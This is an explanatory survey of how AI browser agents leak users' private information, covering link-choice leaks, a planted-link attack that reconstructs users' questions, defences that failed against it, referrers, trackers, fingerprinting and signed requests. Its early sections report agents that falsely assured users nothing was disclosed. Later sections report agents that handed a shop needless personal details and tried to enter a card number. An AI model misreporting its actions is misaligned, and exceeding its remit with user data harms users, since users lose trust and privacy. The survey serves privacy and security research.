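*AgentTell*, the study with the trade-union member example, measured how much remains after allowing for such habits. In each session, an agent first read a page containing a private fact about its user, such as an occupation or a subscription plan. It then did a task on another site, where it could choose a general option or one that matched one of several possible facts. Every option completed the task, and the researchers shuffled the order of the options. The user had told the agent not to tell any website about other accounts or personal details. The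 researchers ran 9,760 sessions with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The second site's access log recorded each choice, so they didn't need a model as judge.

After reading a fact about the user, the agents chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions. They chose that option only 1.2% of the time when the user's fact was a different one. They chose the general option in 31.2% of sessions after reading a fact, compared with 87.2% when they had read nothing about the user. If there are four equally likely facts, the site learns about 1 bit per visit out of a possible 2. When an agent chooses a specific option, the site can infer the fact correctly about 94% of the time.

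Rare facts are harder to infer. If one visitor in 100 belongs to the union, and agents acting for everyone else choose the union's option 1.2% of the time, only about a third of the clicks on it will come from members.

In 1,383 sessions, the agent noted before reaching the second site that it would not share the private fact it had learned, but it still revealed the fact in 56.7% of them. In about a third of all sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. One Claude agent opened the help page for Premium customers and then explained that it had used the plan's name only "internally" to pick the right guide.

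Agents were much better at concealing where the user had an account. Choices that would have named the user's bank or health provider exceeded the baseline by less than 3 percentage points, compared with an average of 83 points for attributes, account settings and items connected with the user. The agents apparently recognised that naming a bank reveals something about the user, but not that opening a guide does too. They also leaked more when the earlier task had required them to use a fact about the user than when the fact had only appeared on the page.

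### Six signals compared

A site can learn from more than which link an agent chooses. Liang and colleagues compared six signals. In each trial, an agent needed one of four kinds of information, and the site tried to identify which kind from the agent's requests. The last column of the table converts accuracy into bits, assuming that wrong guesses are spread evenly across the other three kinds. Perfect accuracy would give 2 bits.

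| Signal | What the site observes | Trials with a signal | Read correctly | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which link the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.6 |
| Presence | Whether a request arrives at all | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.4 |
| Count | How many requests arrive | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.7 |
| Order | In what order the agent opens things | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| Size | How much of a file it asks for | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.4 |
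| Timing | How long it waits | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.4 |

Choice did best because it follows directly from what the agent needs, and it took only one request. Presence gives only a yes or no, so the site needed two rounds to distinguish four needs. The other signals are very noisy. Agents may fetch several pages at once, which scrambles the order, and network delays hide differences in waiting time. Size gives no signal when an agent downloads the whole file, and fewer than half of the trials produced a size signal.

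Choice is also the only one of the six that ordinary menus, filters and lists of links produce. A site would normally have to design a special page to get much from the others. All six tests used the same example question, about why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 in children, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Offering more options doesn't help the site much. When Liang and colleagues went from four options to 16, the most a site could learn from one choice rose from 2 bits to 4, but accuracy fell to 50%. By the same conversion, the site would learn only about 1 bit, less than it learned from four options. When the options overlapped in meaning, accuracy fell from 62% to 13%.

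### From one choice to a profile

Several small choices in a row reveal more than one large one. For example, an agent might choose finance from a list of subjects, then debt, then bonds. The site uses each choice to decide which options to offer next, without asking anything outright. In a test with predefined subjects four levels deep, this gradual approach identified the right one 49% of the time, compared with 14% for a single large choice.

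Liang and colleagues' planted-link attack uses this principle on a site the attacker controls. They tested it on the StackExchange questions and iKAT conversations described earlier, with the same four agents and three models. The attack needed about six choices per question, and the site received only requests for its own pages.

The attacker's score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of the true facts that the attacker found. In one example, the user lives in the Netherlands, is a software engineer, studied computer science and likes cycling. The attacker guesses the country, the job and the cycling correctly, gets half credit for "technical degree" and wrongly adds acid reflux. Precision is 3.5 out of 5, or 0.70, recall is 3.5 out of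 4, or 0.875, and F1 is 0.78.

On the StackExchange questions, the attack recovered the main concepts in the user's question with an average F1 of 0.89. On the iKAT conversations, it recovered facts from the user's profile with an F1 of 0.80. These scores are close to the one in the example, so the attacker recovered most of the information, with some errors. The attack did less well at identifying what the user wanted to do with the subject, picking the correct one of six aims, such as comparing or recommending, for 70% of the StackExchange questions.

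The 0.89 score excludes questions for which the site got no readable series of choices, about 6% of the total. Counting those as zero would lower it to roughly 0.84. The most exposed agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which scored 0.97 on the StackExchange questions and 0.89 on the profiles. The research agent Open Deep Research scored 0.86 and 0.73. Liang and colleagues suggest that when agents summarise their findings or delegate parts of the research, the choices the site can observe reflect the user's needs less clearly.

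A language model wrote the final reconstruction, and it could have produced plausible guesses without any evidence. The researchers checked for this in two ways, using Codex with GPT-5.5. When they replaced only the agent's real choices with random ones, the F1 on the StackExchange questions fell to 0.10. When the model had general knowledge of the subject area but none of the agent's choices, it scored 0.13. The full attack scored 0.81 on this measure, which counts failed attempts as zero. Nearly all the information therefore came from the agent's choices. The studies of domain traces lack comparable baselines, so they cannot establish this as firmly.

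Users would probably not notice the attack from the agent's answers. During the attack, the answers covered 87% of the concepts in the accepted StackExchange answers, compared with 93% without it, and were somewhat longer.

### Why existing defences missed it

Liang and colleagues ran the attack against four defences designed mainly to stop planted instructions from taking over an agent. None lowered the F1 scores by more than 0.03.

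- Spotlighting marks text from the web as untrusted, so that the model won't take it for an instruction.
- Firewalls removes suspicious instructions from incoming pages and unnecessary details from outgoing queries.
- Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's task.
- Fides labels private information and restricts where it can go.

An agent under this attack opens a reference because it needs it for the user's task. The agent isn't following a foreign instruction and its request contains no private text, so the first three defences have little basis for blocking the request.

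Fides comes closest to addressing the problem, since it treats the user's question as confidential and checks outgoing requests. But an agent's choice of link depends on the question, so a request can leak information about the question without containing any of its words. To prevent that leak, Fides would have to block every request the question influenced, which is nearly every request a question-answering agent makes. Liang and colleagues propose instead that agents fetch every linked page and choose among local copies, which cut the F1 to 0.39.

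The defences slightly reduced how often the site got a readable series of choices, from 94% of trials to between 87 and 92% on the StackExchange questions. The researchers adapted all four to their own test setup, where the defences may have worked less well than in the settings they were built for.

### Mirrored pages and planted links

The test conditions made the attack considerably easier. Liang and colleagues saved about 42,000 web pages and ran the agents on the copies. They used trial runs to find out which pages the agents opened early in a task, then planted the link on 2,600 of them. On the live web, an attacker would have to own or alter a page that the agent happens to read, without knowing in advance which pages those are. The 94% success rate in getting readable choices depends on this preparation, because a trial counted as a failure if the agent never opened a page with the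 link. That figure does not show how often an agent would encounter such a link in ordinary use.

A shop or clinic doesn't need to plant anything, because the agent visits it anyway. But it normally sees the agent make only a few choices from its menus, and it can't easily tailor the next options to the last answer. *AgentTell* is the better guide to what such a site can learn, although it used simple pages run on the researchers' own machines, and each page presented the private fact as one of a few distinct options.

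## Web addresses, referrers and cookies

When an agent picks a filter or follows a link, its choice often becomes part of the next page's address. The site would receive the choice anyway, but putting it in the address can spread it further. Sites keep addresses in their logs, analytics scripts send them to other companies, and browsers may pass on all or part of an address when the agent moves to another page.

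### What an address can carry

A web address can contain private facts in its path or in its query string, which consists of named values called parameters. The table shows invented addresses that an agent might open during or soon after the IVF search.

| Kind of data | Part of the address | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Page topic | /prices/ivf-over-40 | Treatment and age group |
| Search terms | ?town=leeds&age=42&max=5000 | Place, exact age and budget |
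| Campaign tag | ?utm_source=newsletter | Where the visitor found the link |
| Account number | /patients/30718/results | Which patient this is, on every visit |
| Access token | ?token=9f3ac2 | Nothing to read, but it may open a private page without a password |

If an agent can see how a site builds its addresses, it can write the second address itself instead of clicking through the site's filters. It can put in whatever it knows, including an exact age where "over 40" would do.

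Tokens are the most dangerous of these because they work for anybody who has them. *Referrer Policy* (Zagi, Moti and Acar, 2025) describes how the rail-booking site Trainline passed other companies tokens that gave access to customers' bookings without a login. In 2021, somebody found the same fault in the password-reset links of UPchieve, a tutoring site, which could have let an outsider take over an account. An agent that opens a booking link from its user's email sends this kind of token.

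### The referrer, step by step

When the agent, reading a thread on the fertility forum, clicks a link to a Leeds clinic, the browser requests the clinic's page and sends all, part or none of the thread's address as the referrer, depending on the forum's referrer policy. (The header is called "Referer", a misspelling from an early version of the standard.) If the clinic's page loads a map and an analytics script from other companies, the browser sends each company all, part or none of the clinic page's address, depending on the clinic's policy.

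W3C's *Referrer Policy*, a standard from the web's main standards body, defines eight settings a site can choose from. The table shows five of them for the case where both sites use encryption.

| Setting | Referrer sent within the forum | Referrer sent to other sites |
|---|---|---|
| no-referrer | Nothing | Nothing |
| same-origin | Whole address | Nothing |
| strict-origin-when-cross-origin (current default) | Whole address | The forum's name only |
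| no-referrer-when-downgrade (old default) | Whole address | Whole address |
| unsafe-url | Whole address | Whole address, even over an unencrypted connection |

Chrome changed its default in August 2020 and Firefox in March 2021, according to the analytics company Plausible. Before these changes, the clinic would have received the thread's address, which might well include the thread's title. Now the clinic normally learns only which forum the visitor came from. The forum's name is still revealing if it refers to fertility, but much less so if the thread is on a general site such as Reddit.

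A site can restore the looser behaviour. In a crawl from San Francisco, Zagi and colleagues found the old default set on 9.95% of sites and unsafe-url on 4.48%. Embedded third parties set most of the unsafe-url policies. Firefox and Safari ignore these settings, but Chrome applies them, and most browser agents run on Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on.

Kagi, a paid search engine, uses the same-origin setting on its search pages, so a site opened from the results can't see that the visitor came from Kagi. A user noticed that Kagi's newer AI assistant lacked both this setting and the link tag that suppresses the referrer. Under the browser default, linked sites would have learned only Kagi's name, so the leak was probably small.

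Browsers add a referrer when they follow a link or load part of a page, but some agents send none. A simple program that fetches an address adds no referrer unless its developer tells it to, and Adobe's *Report on LLM and AI-generated traffic* notes that pages fetched to answer a question are often requested without one. A full browser also sends none if the agent opens an address directly, as a person does by typing it. In *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, Willison (2025) published the headers that ChatGPT's agent sent when he gave it an address to visit. They included no referrer, and another header indicated that no website had started the visit. If the agent had clicked a link on a page, its browser would normally have sent a referrer.

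### Scripts that read the address anyway

A referrer policy controls how much of a page's address the browser sends with a request, but it doesn't stop a script on the page from reading the address and sending it somewhere. A site that adds an analytics company's code to its pages gives that code the same access to the page as the site's own code.

Earlier studies had found such leaks through both request addresses and referrers. According to Zagi and colleagues, Dao and Fukuda found in 2021 that 42% of 307 shopping sites passed personal details, such as names and email addresses, to other companies. Of those sites, 90.8% put the details in the address of a request, and only 2.3% sent them through the referrer. In 2022, Kats and colleagues found that 81.3% of the sites they examined passed on what visitors typed into the site's own search box, usually through the referrer.

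Zagi and colleagues then measured how often scripts get around the policy. In January 2024 they crawled about 124,000 pages on more than 27,000 sites and searched every request to an outside company for the page's address, including encoded versions. On 77.2% of the sites, at least one company received a page's address, or its path or query string, although the policy in force didn't allow it. Google Analytics received this information against the policy on 89% of the sites where it appeared. Only 9.2% of sites leaked this information through the referrer itself. The researchers checked 100 of the full-address cases by hand and found no false alarms.

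In the IVF example, the browser would send an analytics company only the clinic's name as the referrer, but the company's script could add "/prices/ivf-over-40" to the message. Declining cookies might not prevent this. In a small test on 100 sites, scripts got around the referrer policy on 79 sites when the crawler accepted cookies, 74 when it refused them and 72 when it ignored the cookie banner.

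The same scripts run on the websites where people talk to AI systems. For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) signed up to 42 chat services in May 2026, including 17 for health, legal or educational questions, and recorded what each site sent to outside trackers. On the general services, they asked about the weather in a city and then for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. Trackers received conversation titles from 21 of the 42 services and the user's exact words from nine. Eleven of the 13 general services that sent either also sent the user's email address.

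The titles leak because chat services use a short summary of each conversation as the page title, and tracking scripts routinely collect page titles. For the IVF user, the title might be "IVF clinics in Leeds". This leak comes from the user's own browser, so running the agent in the cloud doesn't prevent it, even though that hides the user from the clinic.

### How trackers join visits

Trackers usually use cookies to link visits. When the agent opens the regulator's clinic directory, the tracker's code loads from the tracker's own server, which stores a cookie containing a random number, say 7041, in the agent's browser. If the fertility forum loads code from the same tracker, the browser sends 7041 back, and the tracker can add the forum to the same record. The tracker can do this without knowing the user's name, but if the user signs up for a newsletter on any of these sites and the tracker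 receives the email address, it can tie the whole record to that person.

Browsers can prevent this with storage partitioning, which gives the tracker a separate set of cookies on each site. The tracker would then receive 7041 on the directory and a different number on the forum. It could still try to match the two through the user's IP address, the browser's fingerprint, an email address or an identifier added to a link between the sites.

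A few companies have tracking code on much of the web. HTTP Archive, which surveys the web's technology, found Google Analytics on 53% of websites and Facebook's tracking code on 16%. If each of the four sites in the IVF example independently had a 53% chance of carrying Google Analytics, there would be a 73% chance that at least two of them did. Health sites may well differ from the average, and Google can't always link visits to different sites that carry its code, because Google Analytics normally sets a separate cookie for each site. An agent that opens 100 sites gives any large tracker many more chances to record its visits.

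These tracking methods don't work if the agent doesn't run the page's scripts. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, put up a documentation page and asked nine coding agents and six chat assistants to retrieve it. Nine of the 15 made a single request, and none made more than four. Only three, Aider, OpenCode and Mistral's assistant, used a full browser. The others apparently fetched the page without running scripts, so trackers that depend on scripts would have missed those visits, although the site's own log recorded them. The study used one simple page, and the same product can behave differently in another mode. ChatGPT's assistant fetched Borysenko's page without a browser, but the ChatGPT agent that Willison tested could read a line that a script had added to a page, so a tracker's script would probably have run too.

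### An audit of ten browser assistants

Some AI products create a tracking problem whatever the visited site does. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, studied ten AI assistants installed as browser extensions. Most summarise pages and answer questions about them, so they are closer to helpers than to full agents. But an extension can read the page its user has open, including pages behind a login, and no referrer policy limits that access.

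The researchers, led by Yash Vekaria of the University of California, Davis, visited 20 websites with each assistant. Ten were public and ten were private, including a health portal, an email account and a tax service. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarise the page and answer a question about it, while a proxy on the laptop decrypted and recorded the traffic.

- Harpa sent the complete page to its own servers from all 20 sites, although its listing in the extension store said that it didn't collect user data.
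- Merlin also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the tax service's refund page.
- Merlin sent the user's question, word for word, to Google Analytics.
- Harpa and MaxAI sent the address of the page, and the referrer, to the analytics company Mixpanel.
- TinaMind sent user and chat identifiers to a Google address that, unlike the ordinary Google Analytics one, lets Google combine them with its own cookies.

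The assistant may need to send a page to its own server if the model runs there. Running the model doesn't require sending the user's question to Google Analytics, so that looks like oversharing by the product's developers.

Perplexity's extension handled private pages differently, sending the page's address to Perplexity's server, which fetched the page itself. Because the server wasn't logged in as the user, it couldn't see the private version. It could open the private page, though, if the address contained a working access token. In UC Davis' article about the audit, *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria called Perplexity the most private assistant in the study. (The article lists nine assistants, leaving out Wiseone.)

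The audit also tested whether assistants built profiles. The researchers revealed that their invented user was a wealthy young man from southern California who liked horses, and then asked five yes-or-no questions about him. After the facts had come up in searches, four assistants answered every question correctly. Two of the four, Sider and Monica, had already answered yes on age and interests before the researchers revealed anything, so the result overstates what the assistants had learned.

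### What browser agents accepted and disclosed

An agent also makes the small privacy decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as how to answer a cookie banner. Ukani and colleagues tested this in autumn 2025 with a mock shoe shop. They asked each of eight agents to find the lowest price, which meant following links to pages on other domains that the user had never mentioned. Some of these pages had a cookie banner or asked for a browser permission or personal details.

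The first results column below covers a page that stayed empty until the visitor accepted or refused cookies, with an equally easy button for each. The second covers the Storage Access API, which lets an embedded third party ask to use its cookies despite partitioning. The third shows which details from an earlier chat the agent entered in a form.

| Agent | Cookie banner | Third party's request to use its cookies | Details given to the site |
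|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Accepted | Granted automatically | Email, postcode, login, age, gender, sexual orientation, race |
| Claude for Chrome | Refused | Granted automatically | Age and postcode, only if the price was hidden |
| ChatGPT Agent | Accepted | Ignored | None from the chat |
| Comet | Blocked the banner | Granted automatically | None |
| Nova Act | Accepted | Granted automatically | Not tested |
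| Project Mariner | Told the user it would accept | Ignored | None |
| Director | Refused | Agent never triggered it | As Claude Computer Use, plus a card number |
| Browser Use | Accepted | Denied automatically | Not tested |

When the cookie banner left the page readable, most agents ignored, closed or refused it. The exception was Browser Use with its bundled Chromium, which included an extension that accepts cookies almost everywhere. Browser Use also granted every site permission to send notifications. The paper reports in its text that five agents granted the storage request automatically, but its detailed results show four.

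The most serious finding is that some agents gave away a user's personal details. Ukani and colleagues invented a user called Sarah and told the agents her email address, postcode and usual password, either in stored memories or earlier in the same conversation. One version of the shop showed the price and offered a discount for filling in a form, and another hid the price until the visitor filled in the form. Claude Computer Use and Director disclosed Sarah's details in both versions, including the first, where they could have finished the task without them. Claude Computer Use also tried to enter her card number, but a safety alert stopped it. The other agents mostly entered made-up details, such as a test email address, or reported that they couldn't find a price.

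The agents may have treated the researchers' statement that Sarah used the same login for "most sites" as permission to use it, but that hardly explains why an agent would tell a shoe shop her race. The test pages were also simpler than real shops, and the developers have had a year to change their products. The table is therefore better evidence that these failures happen than of which agent is safest now.

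Four of the agents kept some browsing data from one task to the next. ChatGPT Agent kept only cookies, while Comet, Project Mariner and Director kept more. Director did not tell its users about this or let them delete the data. Nova Act and Browser Use had weaker partitioning than an ordinary Chrome installation, and Comet was the only one that blocked analytics scripts. None of the eight agents sent the "do not track" signals that some browsers offer.

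### OpenAI's check on new addresses

An agent that writes its own web addresses can include private data in them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) described a safeguard against this. OpenAI runs a crawler that collects public addresses without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to open an address automatically, it checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If so, it opens the page; otherwise, it looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

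The planted forum comment tells agents to open a link with the user's email address attached. That link would fail this check because it didn't exist until the agent wrote it, so no crawler could have found it on the public web. The check stops the request without having to recognise the instruction as an attack. It also works where a list of trusted sites would fail, since a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere.

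The check should also catch some ordinary oversharing. An address containing a town, an exact age and a budget has probably never appeared on the public web, so ChatGPT shouldn't open it unasked. An address that filters only for Leeds may well be in the index, and ChatGPT would then open it even though it reveals the user's area.

The check also doesn't prevent an agent's choice among public pages from revealing something about the user. The crawler may well have recorded the clinic's page for patients over 40, for example. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that an attacker can still extract small amounts of information through choices among known addresses. The check may hinder a site that writes new pages in response to each choice, because no crawler will have seen them.

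OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself. The promise doesn't cover an email address typed into a form, which the agent usually sends in the body of the request, or a search query, which the search provider receives whatever pages the agent opens later. Booking links, new pages and unusual search results are often legitimate but absent from the index, so the check may produce a warning for each of them. OpenAI points out that people learn to click through frequent warnings.

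### Removing the referrer

An agent's developer can turn referrers off. This hides the previous site's name from the next site and from the companies whose code that site loads. If the previous site has a loose referrer policy, it also hides the previous page's full address. Turning referrers off helps most when an agent leaves a site with a revealing name, such as a fertility forum. Scripts on a page can still read its address, and the search provider and network operator see what they saw before.

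If an agent withholds referrers, sites can't use them to see where their visitors come from, and some refuse requests that seem to come from unknown sources. The agent can usually get around a refusal by using the same-origin setting, which sends the referrer only within a site. This seems the best default for agents, since it has little downside for the user.

Users who click on an AI system's sources may also reveal which system they were using. SearchPilot's *How does AI traffic show up in analytics* (2026), compiled from other companies' research, shows that ChatGPT's website normally passes its name as the referrer, while its phone apps and most links in Google's AI Mode pass none. However, Ahrefs' *AI Assistants Are Breaking Web Analytics and Hurting Their Future* found a link in a paid ChatGPT account that suppressed the referrer, so the behaviour evidently varies between links and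 versions.

### Removing parameters

Since mid-2025, according to SearchPilot, ChatGPT has added a tag to the links it cites, naming itself as the source. The tag reveals the same thing as the referrer, so removing only the referrer achieves little. Suppose ChatGPT's cloud browser opens a clinic's page on payment plans, and a few minutes later somebody on a home connection in Leeds opens the same page through a link with the ChatGPT tag. If the clinic has few visitors, it can guess that the second visitor is the person the agent was working for, which undoes much of the protection that the cloud browser gave.

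Removing known tags and click identifiers makes this harder and stops trackers from carrying an identifier from one site to another inside a link. Of the agents that Ukani and colleagues tested, Comet and Browser Use removed them to some extent. The pages nearly always still load, but the site loses its record of which link or advertisement brought the visit.

Removing tracking parameters from a web address depends on a list of parameters that are safe to remove. A clinic search fails without the town, and a booking or password-reset link breaks without its token. A tracker can also avoid the list by putting its identifier in the path or renaming the parameter. Parameter removal therefore protects against routine tracking but leaves the user's search terms, which are usually the most private part of the address.

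### Starting each task with no cookies

If an agent deletes its cookies and other stored data after each task, a tracker can't use them to connect Monday's search for an IVF clinic with Tuesday's search for a solicitor. This protects users more than hiding the referrer does, because a record that grows over weeks reveals more than a single visit. It also removes any cookies the agent wrongly accepted.

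Even if an agent starts each task with fresh storage, a tracker on the directory, the forum and both clinics' sites could link the visits within that task unless the browser also partitions storage by site, so an agent needs both protections. Even with both, a local agent's home IP address may let a tracker link separate tasks. Fresh storage should hide the user much better when the agent runs in the cloud, where many customers may share an IP address.

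The main drawback of starting each task with empty storage is that the agent loses every login. If a task requires the user's account at the clinic, the agent has to sign in again, so it handles the password more often. It also loses shopping baskets, language choices and cookie refusals, so it has to answer the same banners again. Some sites may also become harder to open. The request that Willison logged included a cookie that the network company Cloudflare gives to browsers that have passed its bot test, and an agent without one may have to take the test again. A sensible compromise is to keep cookies only for sites where the user has chosen to sign in, and to give every other site empty storage for each task.

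## Headers and browser fingerprints

A site can recognise an agent that starts every task without cookies, because each request includes details about the software that sent it and often about the machine. A combination of these details that distinguishes one client from others is called a fingerprint. A site can read it without storing anything in the browser, so deleting cookies doesn't change it.

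### What each trait describes

Some traits come with every request. The User-Agent header names the browser, its version and the operating system. Client hints, a newer group of headers, give much the same facts in separate fields. Accept-Language lists the user's preferred languages, and headers starting with "Sec-Fetch" give the purpose of the request, such as loading an image or opening a page after a click. If the agent runs scripts, a script on the page can read many more traits.

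The table shows what these traits describe when an agent runs in its user's own browser.

| Trait | Example | Mostly describes |
|---|---|---|
| User-Agent and client hints | Chrome 144 on Linux | The software |
| Accept-Language | Polish, then British English | The user |
| Header order, Sec-Fetch headers | Page opened by a click | The software |
| TLS handshake | 15 encryption methods offered | The software |
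| HTTP/2 settings | Priority weight of 220 | The software |
| Time zone | Europe/London | The user's location |
| Fonts | A typeface bought for work | The machine and, through it, the user |
| Screen size, processor cores | 1440 × 900, 8 cores | The machine |

Few of these traits are private, but together they can single out a machine, and the languages and time zone also reveal something about its owner. When an agent runs in the cloud, the traits describe the provider's machine, except for any language or time zone settings the provider copies from the user.

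### The handshake as a short code

Besides the site's name, the ClientHello that opens a secure connection lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) that the client supports. Programs differ in what they list, and JA4 is a method of condensing the list into a short code. Kang and colleagues found that most of their agents' codes started with t13d1516h2, which breaks down as follows:

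- t: the connection uses TCP, the older of the web's two transport protocols (QUIC is the newer one)
- 13: TLS version 1.3
- d: the message contains a site name
- 15: the number of cipher suites
- 16: the number of extensions
- h2: the client prefers HTTP/2

The rest of the code is two hashes, one of the cipher suites and one of the extensions and signature methods. JA4 sorts the extensions before hashing them, because Chrome shuffles their order and would otherwise have a different code on every connection.

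Sending a different User-Agent header doesn't change the JA4 code, which depends on the program's encryption library. But all browsers built on Chromium use much the same library, so JA4 is better at separating browsers from simple scripts than one browser agent from another. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) recorded 21 different codes from 12 automated tools and from browsers they used by hand. ChatGPT's cloud-run agent offered 28 cipher suites and had a code that no other client in the study shared. The local agents mostly had the same codes as ordinary Chrome.

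Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, trained a classifier to separate malicious bots from ordinary clients by their JA4 records, and it reached an F1 score of 0.97. The score is hard to interpret because they labelled a record malicious if the application's name contained "bot", and that name seems to have been among the classifier's inputs. Their account of the method's limits is more useful. If a program drives a real copy of Chrome, its handshake is identical to that of a person using Chrome, and some specialised software can imitate a browser's handshake.

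After the handshake, a client that uses HTTP/2 sends the server a limit on how much data it will accept at once and may rank its requests by priority. Kang and colleagues found that the agent Browser Use gave its third request a priority weight of 220, while the other five agents in the study gave theirs 256. These settings come from the software, but the handshake can also reveal details of the hardware. Chromium lists one family of ciphers first if the processor has special circuits for it and another if it doesn't, and this difference alone split the six agents into two groups.

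### A shared fingerprint in the cloud, a personal one at home

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents about 1,000 times each on a test website, where they booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Two of the agents, Meta's Manus and ChatGPT's agent, ran in the cloud. Manus had the same fingerprint in 96.6% of its runs. It consistently reported a 1280 × 1100 screen, six processor cores, no installed fonts and a UTC time zone, which does not reveal where its user lives. ChatGPT's agent had seven fingerprints, and the most common appeared in 64% of runs. It always reported a 1280 × 960 screen, 13 processor cores and Calibri as its only font. Fayolle and colleagues found the same screen size and number of cores in a separate experiment, so these values seem to be properties of the product.

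The clinic in the IVF example could therefore recognise ChatGPT's agent from its 13 cores and single font, but every other customer's agent would have those features too. By the figures in *FP-Agent*, the seven fingerprints have an entropy of about 1.4 bits. Even if each user got the same fingerprint every time, which the study gives no reason to believe, more than a third of the product's customers would on average share it.

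Local agents, by contrast, had essentially the same fingerprints as the computers they ran on. On the same Mac, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use all shared a fingerprint, and the number of fingerprints from each local agent closely followed the number of computers the researchers had installed it on. A local agent therefore probably exposes its user to the same kind of tracking as ordinary browsing does.

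An agent in the user's own browser can expose more than the fingerprint. Fayolle and colleagues note that an extension such as Claude for Chrome can inherit the browser's cookies. A clinic's website can then recognise a user who has visited it before. Browser Use and Crawl4AI, an open-source tool for collecting web pages, start with a fresh session by default, which removes the cookies but doesn't change the screen, fonts or processor.

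### Recognising the product

Three studies trained classifiers to identify which agent, if any, made a visit. Wang and colleagues compared their seven agents with 56 students, who did the same three tasks on their own computers. Kang and colleagues recorded 30 runs from each of six agents, along with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. Fayolle and colleagues collected 1,383 visits from six agents, several older automation tools and the researchers themselves. The table gives the F1 scores.

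| Study | Handshake and connection | Headers | Browser traits | Behaviour | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | – | – | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Kang and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.79 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 0.42 | Included in browser traits | 0.93 | – | 0.99 |

Behaviour separated the agents almost perfectly in both studies that measured it. Wang and colleagues found that Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT's agent pasted text into forms, while Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern, another open-source agent, sent keystrokes a few milliseconds apart. Claude for Chrome normally filled a field in one go. When the researchers told it to type, its keystrokes were less than a millisecond apart. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked on, while the students' pointers left a continuous trail. With browser traits alone, the classifier kept confusing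 the three local agents that had the same fingerprint on the Mac.

These habits depend partly on the page. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser traits brought it back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. A short visit also gives a site less behaviour to analyse. Wang and colleagues' combined score levelled off after about a minute, and Kang and colleagues needed three requests to get above 0.6.

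Headers and handshakes were much worse at telling similar products apart. In Kang and colleagues' test, the classifier never identified Google's Gemini agent from its handshake or its headers, because the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost the same. All three reported headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window, and none sent an Accept-Language header. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three products may share infrastructure. The researchers may also have run all three models in the same kind of browser, in which case the similarity comes from the test setup.

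Their header-order results also need some caution. Nearly every page visit by every agent had its headers in a new order (207 out of 210 for Claude), which Kang and colleagues attribute to agents rearranging headers to suit the task. That explanation is hard to believe for agents that work from screenshots, since the browser assembles the headers and the model never sees them. The variation could also be a recording fault, because their server was written in Go, whose standard library doesn't keep headers in their original order. The paper gives no comparable count for the human visits.

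The near-perfect scores would probably not hold up on a busy website. Wang and colleagues' classifier could choose only among seven known agents and "human", so it would misclassify any new agent. Its test set contained only about 109 human visits. Even if it classified all of them correctly, its true false alarm rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, if one visit in 100 came from an agent, nearly three in four alarms would be false.

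Wang and colleagues also tested two free controls that Cloudflare offers for blocking AI bots. The controls stopped only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's public list of bots, so Cloudflare probably stopped it because it identifies itself. The test predates the controls for individual agents that Cloudflare introduced in November 2026 and didn't include the company's paid products.

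### Recognising the user

None of the three studies tested whether a site can link two visits to the same user, and their designs would have made it difficult. Kang and colleagues had all participants use the same laptop, supplied by the researchers, to keep the participants' own addresses out of the logs. Fayolle and colleagues used two laptops. Wang and colleagues had 56 students use their own machines, but put them all in a single class called "human" and turned off the scripts that would have collected identifying details.

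The evidence that a site could link an agent's visits by its browser traits is indirect. Local agents kept the same traits from run to run on the same machine, and the surveys of human users show that such traits are often unique to one machine. It therefore seems very likely that a site could link two visits by a local agent, at least until the browser updates or the user buys a new screen. For cloud-run agents, the experiments suggest that a site could not link visits this way, although researchers with one or a few accounts can't rule out that a provider gives each customer a slightly different machine.

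A site that recognises the agent product could more easily link visits by a local agent. If one visitor in 500 has the same browser traits as the IVF user's laptop and one in 200 uses the same agent, only one in 100,000 has both, assuming the two are unrelated. The clinic could also distinguish the agent's visits from the user's own visits on the same laptop.

However, an agent hides its user's typing rhythm and mouse movements, which can identify a person, and replaces them with patterns that every user of the product shares.

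### Signed requests

Some agents now prove which product they are by using Web Bot Auth, a method that Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. An agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own website. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and adds three headers, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers, and a pointer to the published key. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the published key once and checks the signatures against it.

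The signature must cover the name of the site receiving the request and come with a creation time, an expiry time and a key identifier. Covering the page's path and the search terms is optional. A form's contents are covered only if the agent also sends and signs a digest of them, a short code calculated from the text. A valid signature therefore proves which operator sent a request to the clinic's site, but not necessarily which page it requested. The draft standard recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether somebody has copied and resent a signed request.

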